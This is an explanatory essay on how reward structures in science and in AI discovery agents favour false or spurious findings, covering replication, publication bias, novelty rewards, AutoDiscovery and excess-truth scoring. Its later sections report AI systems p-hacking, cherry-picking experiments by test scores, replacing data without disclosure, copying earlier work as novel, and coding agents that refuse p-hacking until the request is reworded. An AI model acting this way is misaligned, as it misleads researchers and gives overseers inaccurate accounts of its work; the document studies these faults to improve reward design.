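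About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was significant and in the same direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Thirteen ways of judging success gave rates from 29% to 75%, but the highest rate came from pooling the new data with the original data, which journals had selected for being positive.

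A replication rate of 49% doesn't mean that 51% of the findings were false, because some real effects are much smaller than the original estimates and even a large replication can miss them. For 9.7% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the *opposite* direction. Chance would produce this in only about 1% of papers if all the failures were effects of exactly zero, so some effects probably reverse from one setting to another. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) points out that Ioannidis's framework can't represent such reversals, because it treats every hypothesis as either true or false.

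SCORE didn't find a quick, reliable way to predict which papers will replicate, though one would make an attractive reward. The New York Times (2026) reported that AI predictions were better than chance but far from perfect.

### The missing null results

A null result is one that shows no significant effect. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract information from about 100,000 political science articles. Among those that used statistics, over 90% highlighted a significant result in the abstract, and fewer than 2% reported only null results. They estimated that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to be published. This range depends on assumptions about how many tests would have been significant without p-hacking or selective publication. The estimate also combines several causes,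 since researchers may p-hack a null result or not submit it, and journals may reject it.

The imbalance is smaller in some areas of medicine. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of positive antidepressant trials get published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

Publication bias also makes errors harder to correct. In 2011 the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology published a series of studies by Daryl Bem that seemed to show that people can sense the future. *Study preregistration* (2026) recounts that the methods were similar to those of many mainstream psychology studies, so critics worried that much of that work was equally unreliable. But until a few years before Smaldino and McElreath wrote, the journal refused to publish failed replications of studies that had appeared there.

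#### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, so a positive result doesn't help them get published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

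The two groups of papers are not fully comparable. *Positive result rates in psychology* (Scheel, 2019), an earlier version of the analysis, found that about two thirds of the registered reports were replications, whereas none of the ordinary papers were. Among registered reports of original work, 54% of first hypotheses were supported, which is still far below 96%, although this group had only 26 papers.

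With a power of 0.8 and a significance level of 0.05, a 54% success rate implies that roughly 65% of the hypotheses were true. Ordinary papers testing the same mix could reach 96% only if they found support for every true hypothesis and nearly 90% of the false ones. Simmons and colleagues got a false-positive rate of 61% by combining four kinds of flexibility, so p-hacking of that sort is probably not the whole explanation. Many null results must have gone unpublished, unless psychologists save registered reports for ideas they doubt.

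Other comparisons find smaller gaps. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in sport and exercise science, 70% of first hypotheses in registered reports were supported, against 86% in ordinary papers. With only ten registered reports, that difference could be chance. The difference was clearer when all hypotheses were counted, at 54% against 79%. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) cites two studies that grouped registered reports with studies that had only a plan recorded in advance. The positive rates were 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other. The differences in all of these studies are in the same direction, but none of the studies assigned papers to a format at random.

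### How rewards select bad methods without cheating

If p-hacking needs no intent to deceive, better intentions won't eliminate it. Smaldino and McElreath argued that bad methods can spread even if scientists never respond to incentives. They showed this with a simulation of 100 laboratories whose staff never cheat.

Each laboratory has a statistical power and a level of effort, which is the care it takes to avoid false positives. Effort ranges from 1 to 100, and more of it slows the laboratory down. At the start, every laboratory has a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each publication earns the laboratory a point.

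After each round, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most points founds a new laboratory, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes.

A laboratory can publish more by reducing its effort. With an effort of 75, it starts a study in 63% of rounds and 12.5% of its studies are positive, which gives about 0.08 publications per round. With an effort of 1, it starts a study every round, and its false-positive rate is 67%. As a result, 68% of its studies are positive and it publishes almost nine times as much, but the share of its findings that are false rises from 36% to 88%. Most of the gain in publications comes from the extra false positives, and only a small part from working faster.

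In the simulation, effort fell to near the minimum, although no laboratory decided to be careless. Laboratories that happened to be a little less careful published more and had more successors.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories replicate one another's work and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the value of a publication. Effort still fell, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications, because some careless laboratories escaped replication by luck. Those laboratories had the highest scores, and the highest scorers started the new laboratories.

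Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the original simulation from its written description and got a different result in one case because the original code contained an error. Laboratories could inherit a tendency to replicate, but the program ignored it. With this fixed, replication took over almost completely for a while. Journals in the model publish every replication, which earns the laboratory half a point, whereas a careful laboratory can expect only 0.125 points from testing a new hypothesis. Laboratories therefore did replications, with less and less effort, until careless work on new hypotheses earned even more. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) issued a correction, and the original paper's main conclusion stood. The corrected results suggest that rewarding replications will produce replications, but not necessarily careful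 ones.

A simulation like this shows that the argument is consistent, but real science may not work this way. The result depends on journals rejecting all negative results on new hypotheses. A follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), found that publishing negative results and changing how funders choose projects can slow the decline.

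#### Why publishing null results isn't enough

Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, gives an argument about when to stop working on a study and publish it. The argument doesn't involve p-hacking or publication bias. A scientist can choose how likely a result should be to hold up before she submits it. A higher probability takes longer to reach, so she completes fewer studies. Peer reviewers try to accept only results that will hold up, but they miss some errors.

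The scientist tries to maximize her credit per year, which is the number of studies she completes multiplied by the average credit per study. That average includes some credit for published errors. The benefit to society is calculated the same way, except that published errors are worth less to society than to the scientist, and may do harm. Heesen proves that under these conditions the value of p that earns the most credit is never higher than the one that is best for society, and is usually lower.

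Suppose a scientist who aims for a probability p of being right works at a speed of 1 − p², a curve that Heesen uses as an illustration. Suppose also that reviewers accept every correct result and half of the errors, and that a published error earns as much credit as a correct result but is worth nothing to society. She would then earn the most credit by aiming for a 33% chance of being right, although society would do best if she aimed for 58%.

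Even the socially optimal level of certainty is below 100%, because complete certainty would take forever. The gap between the social optimum and the scientist's own disappears if reviewers never accept errors, because errors then earn nothing. It shrinks if scientists later lose credit for published errors. Publishing null results and fixing the analysis in advance don't close it, because the scientist in this model has no reason to hide null results or change the analysis afterward. An agent rewarded for each accepted paper faces the same trade-off, but spends computing time instead of years.

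### Where the comparison with AI agents holds and fails

The formula for positive predictive value applies unchanged to agents, since it doesn't depend on who runs the test. Whether today's agents p-hack is an empirical question, covered in a later section. The evidence from human science is less useful for predicting how fast problems will develop with agents and what will stop them.

An agent can run another analysis in seconds, whereas a psychologist who wants another 20 participants has to find and pay them. If the agent runs 100 independent tests of a false hypothesis at a 5% significance threshold, it has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one positive result.

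Analysis that takes little effort also helps people who check findings. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, a contributor named Jessica describes asking the coding agent Claude Code to reproduce an old study and then vary the analysis in many ways. This was much faster than asking a graduate student. But the agent summarized the results by counting how often the effect was significant. That count has no clear meaning because the variations aren't a random sample of anything. It would also make a poor reward, since an agent could raise it by adding slight variations of an analysis that found a significant effect.

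Copies of an agent share its errors, so they can't independently check its findings. The calculation in which one replication raised the share of true findings from 10% to 63% assumed independent errors. If a copy of the same agent reruns the same analysis on the same data, it will confirm every false finding, and the share will stay at 10%. New data would help weed out findings that were due to chance, but not those caused by a bug or misconception that both copies have. Human laboratories also share some misconceptions, but rarely all of them.

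Reward also changes an agent more directly than it changes a scientist. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, methods spread slowly, as new laboratories copy successful ones. Reinforcement learning is much faster. Within a few dozen rounds, Si and colleagues' model was proposing little besides two simple tweaks. This speed could also help developers, who can change a reward function in an afternoon and retrain, while universities have struggled for decades to change what they reward.

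Rewarding null results as much as positive ones would remove the reason to p-hack, but the easiest way to get a null result is to run a bad study with too little data to find anything. Registered reports avoid this problem because reviewers judge the design before the results exist, and something similar may be possible for agents.

Agents don't have careers or reputations. This removes some sources of bias, since an agent has no famous theory of its own to defend or promotion to seek, although the company that built it may want impressive results. It also removes a deterrent to dishonest reporting. Simmons and colleagues expected their disclosure rules to work because an author who hides an analysis would have to write something false, and might lose a career over it. For an agent, the expected penalty for a false statement in a methods section is only the amount the reward function subtracts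 for it, multiplied by the chance that someone notices.

### Learning from a literature without failures

Agents may also be biased before anyone rewards them, because they learned about science from a literature that contains few failures. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to measure this imbalance with a "null result gap", which is the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35.

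Chauhan argues that AI systems then widen the gap, because literature searches favour papers with positive results, language models summarise those papers too confidently, and automated reviewers rate confident claims more highly. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined multiplier of 2.18.

These numbers are weak. The gaps rest on the assumption that a failed replication proves a claim false, and they come from fields that Chauhan chose because their replication problems are well documented. The multipliers are loosely adapted from findings in other settings, and Chauhan says they weren't measured on any working AI scientist. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two shares. Chauhan therefore calls the product an index, but it is unclear what an index of 1.22 predicts.

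The underlying worry is still reasonable. Suppose an agent has learned from the literature that half of all hypotheses like its own are true, when the real figure is 5%. After a positive result from a test with a power of 0.8, it will be 94% confident in a finding that has a 46% chance of being true. The bias isn't inevitable, because the literature also includes papers about failed replications. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use, which did badly in a large replication in 2016. An agent that finds only the earlier papers might propose new research based on the idea, but finding the replication as well would give it a reason not to.

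*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a direct test in which language models would see only what was known when each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials began, and would estimate its probability of success. The paper predicts that the models will be too optimistic about trials that failed, but reports no results. The test would be most convincing with trials that ended after the models' training, since a model may otherwise remember the outcome. It should also compare the average forecast with the actual success rate across all the trials, because even an unbiased forecaster will have been too optimistic about the ones that failed.

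## Novelty and why paying for surprise favours error

A scheme that rewards positive results gives the same reward for confirming what is already well known as for a real discovery. Developers who want discoveries can add a bonus for novelty, and a convenient measure of novelty is how unexpected a result was. But unexpected results are false more often than expected ones are, so unless someone checks the results before the agent is rewarded, the largest bonuses go to the results most likely to be wrong.

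### New to whom?

Novelty is the degree to which a finding goes beyond what a stated group already knew or expected. The group could be the agent itself, the published literature, or experts in the field, and a finding can be new to one but not to another. In 1994 the journal Diabetes Care published a method for estimating the area under a blood-sugar curve by dividing it into trapezoids. This was evidently new to the author and reviewers, but it was the trapezoidal rule, taught in introductory calculus. Experts also know things that nobody has published, such as which reactions never work, so a finding can be new to the literature but already known to them.

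Novelty is easy to confuse with surprise, which is how unlikely a group thought a finding was before seeing the evidence. The next unknown digit of pi is new to everyone, but it isn't surprising. It also has almost no importance, meaning that little depends on it. Priority concerns who gets credit for finding a result first.

Whom a result should be new to depends on the purpose of the reward. A journal gains nothing by publishing an old theorem, but an agent that works one out without having seen it has shown the skill its developers want, so a training reward could reasonably give full credit. However, the theorem may have been in the agent's training data, and recalling a proof takes much less skill than finding one.

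### Old results that looked new

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

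The solutions were correct, and they were new to Bloom. The mistake was to treat one expert's knowledge as the whole literature. The search was still useful because, as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) points out, mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved. A reward for finding forgotten papers would have been justified here, as long as nobody called it a reward for solving problems.

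AI has since solved many problems that really were open, but telling these apart from rediscoveries still takes effort. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a community record of AI work on Erdős problems. It lists about 60 results that AI reached largely on its own, with no known comparable earlier work. For about 25 more, someone found such work afterwards. Nearly 30% of the results that at first looked new therefore had a precedent, and the share may rise as people keep searching.

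An agent may also copy earlier work and present it as its own. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals and papers written by AI. In 24% of them, the method either matched earlier work step by step or borrowed a significant part of it without credit, and the original authors agreed. Including cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the original authors raises the share to 36%. One proposal's "resonance graph" was a 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" under another name. The proposal came from a 2024 study in which experts had rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones. Those experts weren't looking for copying and missed it in this proposal.

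Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume there was copying to find, and they had no human-written proposals for comparison, so the 24% figure isn't evidence that AI systems copy more than people do. But their study shows that ordinary expert review can miss copying.

Automated checks also often missed disguised copying. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When an LLM saw a proposal next to its source, it recognised the copy 89% of the time. When the LLM had to search for the source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals they tried. Finding the earlier paper was harder than recognising the copy, so an agent rewarded for passing such a search could earn the reward by describing existing work in different vocabulary.

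### A checked proof with disputed credit

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) cover a dispute over credit for the theorem, whose truth is not in question. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model. In November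 Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy AI assistance, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force.

On either account, the September theorem was new to the published literature, but the two sides disagree about whether the method was new to the agents. Checking the proof can't settle this, because a proof is equally valid whether its author invented the method or heard about it. Settling it would take a record of what the agents and the people directing them had seen. The distinction matters for rewards as well as reputations, because if an agent is rewarded for publishing first, using other people's unpublished ideas is an easy way to earn the reward.

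### LLM judges of novelty

Comparing an idea with the literature is slow. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of ideas. Developers of systems that generate ideas therefore often have an LLM judge novelty.

Sternlicht and colleagues tested six such judges on conference papers whose reviewers had agreed about their originality, and on ideas from an LLM. Small changes in wording had large effects. For example, telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and move its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. The same change helped one judge and hurt another. Longer reasoning and access to related papers helped little. Some combinations of judge and settings worked well, with one judge scoring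 92.5 out of 100 on one of the tests, but a developer needs labelled examples to find them.

LLM judges also seem to favour machine-written ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions from GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from published computer science papers. Two human experts and two LLM judges picked the less obvious question in each of 50 pairs. The experts chose the published paper's question in 78% and 56% of the pairs, while the LLM judges chose GPT-5.5's in 82% and 52%. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed close to the background papers.

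The set-up explains part of the judges' preference for the machine-written questions. The judges scored five of them against one human question, and only the best of the five counted, so random variation in the scores would favour the machine. The set-up doesn't explain why the experts, who saw the best of the five, still preferred the human question.

In the largest comparison, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), LLMs proposed hypotheses based on recent preprints, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated hypotheses derived from their own work. The scores of three LLM judges never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Existing automated methods did about as well as chance at picking the more novel of two hypotheses. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings picked correctly 69% of the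 time in biology and 64% in social science. For comparison, two human reviewers agree about which of two conference papers is better 61% of the time. A judge can therefore partly learn experts' taste, though it might lose its accuracy once agents were rewarded for getting high scores from it.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored research ideas by whether they resembled later papers and how successful those papers were. An LLM proposed 200 ideas, half of them after reading papers published before June 2023, and Jiang compared each idea with papers from the following 30 months. Among the ideas based on reading, those that an LLM judge had rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that LLMs overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But an idea that matched no paper from those 30 months scored zero, which might well happen to a very original idea. The model's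 training data also ran to December 2023, six months past the cut-off, so some of its successful ideas may have come from papers it was trained on.

### Paying more for unlikely results

A developer can measure surprise without a judge, by how improbable a hypothesis seemed before the test. A common measure is −log₂(prior), where the prior is the probability that the hypothesis is true, given what people knew then. A hypothesis with a prior of 1/2 scores 1 point, one with a prior of 1/4 scores 2, and one with a prior of 1/1,000 scores almost 10.

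Suppose an agent collects these points whenever a test gives a significant result, with a power of 0.8 and a significance level of 0.05. For a prior of p:

expected pay = (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)) × −log₂(p)

| Prior | Expected pay per test | Share of significant results that are true | Expected pay if only true ones count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 94% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 14% | 0.053 |
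| 0.001 | 0.51 | 1.6% | 0.008 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.0016% | 0.00002 |

The agent earns more reward from hypotheses with thousand-to-one odds against them than from those as likely to be true as false, although more than 98% of its findings from the unlikely group are false. As the prior shrinks further, the reward grows without limit, because the bonus keeps growing while the chance of a significant result never falls below 5%. The reward also dips in the middle of the table, so a developer who tried it only on moderately unlikely hypotheses might not notice the problem.

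Rewarding only findings that turn out to be true reverses the order, so that even bets earn 0.40 and thousand-to-one shots earn 0.008. This reward is highest for hypotheses with a prior of about 37%, which are uncertain enough to be worth testing but still true fairly often. Imperfect confirmation also favours even bets. If someone repeats each significant test once on new data, and the agent is rewarded only when both tests succeed, even bets earn 0.32 and thousand-to-one shots earn 0.03.

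### AutoDiscovery

AutoDiscovery, by Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), is the best-known system that rewards surprise. The user supplies a dataset but no research question, and the system looks for results that reverse an LLM's beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because a 2023 study by Feng Shi and James Evans had linked surprising combinations of ideas to scientific impact.

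The system computes the reward for a hypothesis in five steps. The numbers here are an illustration with ten answers at each stage.

1. It asks the LLM ten times whether the hypothesis is true. Say 2 answers are yes.
2. It turns the answers into a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. The two parameters are one plus the number of yes answers and one plus the number of no answers, so this is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25.
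3. The agent writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the dataset. The system then shows the LLM the results and asks ten more times. Say 9 answers are now yes. It adds these to the earlier counts, which gives Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55.
4. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far the belief has moved. Here it is about 2.4.
5. If the mean has moved from one side of 0.5 to the other, the hypothesis counts as a surprise and earns 1. Otherwise it earns 0.

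A tree search selects what to test next. Each node is a hypothesis, and the LLM proposes new ones after reading the results from higher up the same branch. The search favours branches with a high average reward and gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited, so that one early success doesn't use up the whole budget.

The size of the shift doesn't affect the reward. Going from 4 yes answers to 6 also earns 1, although the divergence is only about 0.26. A change that small can be sampling noise. If the LLM's answers were coin flips both before and after the test, the reward would register a surprise 39% of the time with ten answers at each stage. Sampling more answers would lower this only to about 25%. LLMs usually answer more consistently than that, but the reward is least reliable for hypotheses on which the LLM is undecided.

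#### Results and missing corrections

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 datasets. People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering then rated the findings from four datasets. They agreed that 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises were surprising, compared with 11% when the reward came from asking the LLM directly whether a result was surprising. Among the annotators who knew the subject best, the figure for AutoDiscovery was similar, at 62%.

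This is good evidence that the reward tracks human surprise, but little evidence that the findings are true, since a false finding can surprise people just as much as a true one. In a sample from one dataset, annotators judged about 98% of the experiments to be valid and correctly coded. That rules out many bugs, but a correct analysis can still pick up a chance pattern.

Neither the reward nor the search corrects for the number of hypotheses tried. If all 500 hypotheses about a dataset were false, about 25 would still pass a test at the 5% significance level. Any of these that the LLM had rated unlikely could earn the reward and steer the search towards similar hypotheses. Follow-up tests on the same data wouldn't reliably remove the errors, but setting aside part of each dataset for a final check would help.

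In many of the surprises, the LLM instead predicted a relationship that the data didn't support. These can be errors too, because a small dataset often fails to show a real effect.

Researchers who build curious agents long ago met a similar problem, the "noisy TV problem", which Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. An agent rewarded for observations it can't predict may end up watching random noise, which never becomes predictable. The usual remedy is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve. Noise then brings no reward, because the agent can't learn to predict it. For a discovery agent, this would mean rewarding changes of belief that improve its predictions of new data, rather than any large change of belief.

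### Excess truth

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, use a score that gives credit for surprise without favouring long shots. They call it excess truth:

R = Σ (truth − π)

For each claim, truth is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. A panel of other LLMs estimates the probability that the claim holds, and π is that estimate after calibration. Calibration adjusts the panel's estimates so that, for example, about 30% of the claims rated at 30% hold.

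An agent with no information beyond the panel's has an expected score of zero, whatever it proposes. On claims with a π of 0.3, it gains 0.7 for the 30% that hold and loses 0.3 for the 70% that don't, which averages to zero. On claims with a π of 0.001, it gains 0.999 once in a thousand times and loses 0.001 otherwise, so proposing very unlikely claims gives no advantage either. To score above zero on average, the agent needs information that the panel lacks. If it can pick out claims that the panel rates at 30% but that hold 80% of the time, it gains an average of 0.5 per claim.

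Computing R requires knowing which claims are true, so Yang and Shi used two public tables of completed experiments. The main one, NAS-Bench-201, gives the accuracy of every small neural network in one family on three image datasets. A typical claim is that changing one connection in the network helps more when another connection is missing. It counts as true if the difference is at least 2 percentage points, in the same direction, on all three datasets. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true. The other table, HPOBench, covers training settings, and 41 of its 296 claims are true.

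#### The gain from selecting claims

When Yang and Shi asked Claude Sonnet for ten claims about NAS-Bench-201, 79% were true and R averaged 1.10. An automated optimiser then searched for a better harness, meaning the instructions and steps around the model. The best harness had Sonnet draft 30 claims. In a separate call, Sonnet kept the ten that best fitted a rule, which was that it should think a claim at least 55% likely to be true but expect other models to put it below 50%. R rose to 2.87, and 83% of the claims were true. Keeping the ten claims most likely to be true gave no gain over asking for ten directly.

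Yang and Shi registered this test in advance and ran it on fresh outputs, so the gain is probably more than luck in picking the best harness. However, they report that only 1.04 of the 1.77 came from credit for true claims. The rest came from avoiding false ones, mostly claims that just missed the 2-point threshold. The gain also depended on a few recurring claims, and it nearly vanished against the original comparison runs when Yang and Shi removed the ten that contributed most. Allowing for this repetition widened the 90% interval from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. Sonnet may not have followed the rule as written, since the claims it kept were not the ones it rated as likely when asked separately. The test covered one model on one table.

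#### Optimising for an LLM judge

Yang and Shi also evolved a harness to score well with an LLM judge that rated novelty and quality. It raised the judge's scores in every comparison, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. For Claude Opus on NAS-Bench-201, it fell from 87% to 28%. The harness excluded two kinds of claim as obvious to experts, and these were the kinds most often true. The share of true claims fell similarly with three models and on both tables, but the harness came from a single run of the optimiser, so the result doesn't show how often optimising for a judge reduces accuracy this much.

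Excess truth (R) didn't always fall when a smaller share of claims was true. For GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201, R rose by 1.04 while the share of true claims fell from 69% to 26%. This can happen because a false claim incurs only a small penalty if the panel also doubted it. A claim with a π of 0.05 that is true a quarter of the time scores 0.2 on average. Yang and Shi therefore count a rise in R as an improvement only if the share of true claims stays at or above 80% of its earlier value.

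An earlier version of Yang and Shi's surprise score had a worse flaw. They had asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher under some condition, and treated the remainder as the probability that it was lower. But the remainder also covered no difference, the outcome the panel usually thought most likely, so true claims that an effect was lower never counted as surprising. Under this score, preregistered tests confirmed that first letting Claude models run cheap experiments led to more surprising truths. For two of the three successful combinations of model and table, most of the gain came from a shift towards "higher" claims. When Yang and Shi asked about all three possibilities, the advantage disappeared or became inconclusive. Preregistration had locked in the flawed score, and an outside audit found the problem.

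Using excess truth as a reward in real research would be harder. Yang and Shi calibrated the panel with the answers to every possible claim, which nobody has for an open question. The panel also needs about as much knowledge as the agent. If it has less, the agent can score well by recalling facts the panel lacks, including ones that experts have known for years.

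## How AI agents select analyses and results

Agents have the same freedom in analysis that let Simmons and colleagues appear to show that a song makes people younger, and several teams have measured how agents use it. Selective analysis means choosing what to run, report or conclude based on the results, without telling the reader. Suppose an agent studies whether a job-training programme raised earnings. It selects the analysis if it drops participants over 60 because the effect is significant without them. It selects the result if it runs 18 regressions and reports only the one with a significant effect. It selects the interpretation if it reports all 18 accurately but concludes that the programme works because two were significant, without having decided beforehand what would count as success.

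An agent that explores honestly may run the same 18 regressions, but it discloses them alongside the result it highlights, so that readers can see how many the finding was picked from.

### Four suspected faults

Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting the more flattering of two metrics, and picking experiments by their test results. The models behind these systems may have memorised any public dataset, so the team invented a task. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system has to develop a method that predicts the labels.

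For the benchmark test, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets with meaningless names. In some runs, the list also showed the best accuracy that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist-v2 picked from the easiest of five difficulty tiers 47% of the time when it could see these accuracies, and 18% of the time when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory's choices didn't depend on difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

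To look for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no legitimate method could score much above 80% or 70%. Across 20 runs of each system, they found no case of training on the test data. But four runs of The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 97% or more. The system had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and some of its papers didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two runs, without disclosing it.

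The metric test used two made-up scores, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. Wrong labels in the test set lowered one score more than the other. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower one. When the colour-weighted score came first, it usually reported both. It left out the colour-weighted score three times, each time when that score was lower, but with so few runs this could be chance. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used measures of its own choosing instead, which is careless but not cherry-picking.

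The fourth suspicion was correct. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test accuracy. They had the system's own LLM pick the best of each five. (Validation data are for choosing between methods, and test data are for a single final measurement.) They then reversed the test accuracies, changed nothing else, and had the system choose again. If the system ignored test results, its choices would stay the same.

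| System | Picked the best in training and validation: original test scores | Reversed | Picked the worst in training and validation: original test scores | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Some of this shift may be reasonable suspicion, since a careful person would also question an experiment with high validation accuracy and low test accuracy. But once test scores influence the choice, they no longer measure the chosen method fairly. If five methods are all 70% accurate and an agent reports whichever does best on a 500-question test, it will report about 72.4% on average. Luo and colleagues call this fault "positive result bias" in their NeurIPS abstract. It occurs because the systems pass test results to the selection step, so developers could largely remove it by withholding those results.

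#### Can an auditor tell?

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outsider could catch the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ones did. Given only the finished paper, the LLM was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the execution logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 46% to 80%, because the code shows where the test data went.

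The systems had rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics on their own, so the team planted these faults by hand and edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Even when it had the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have one.

### Asking an agent for a finding

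Most researchers give a dataset and a request to a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, rather than using a complete AI scientist. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, ran 640 sessions with these two agents on data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests to p-hack. When the prompt instead described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried many specifications (combinations of variables, sample and statistical model) to find larger estimates. The refusals therefore depended on the wording, since the statistical work was much the same. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, summarise this line of work as showing that explicit prompting can inflate estimates, while hinting at a preferred direction moves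 them only modestly.

Agents can also produce false findings when the prompt contains no request for p-hacking, open or disguised. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and let it choose which outcome, follow-up date, participants and control variables to use. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%.

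If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time. Opus's rate is roughly what this would give, but Luna must have searched more widely. Luna did about as badly on real data from three economics experiments after the researchers had scrambled the treatment or invented one, reporting a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

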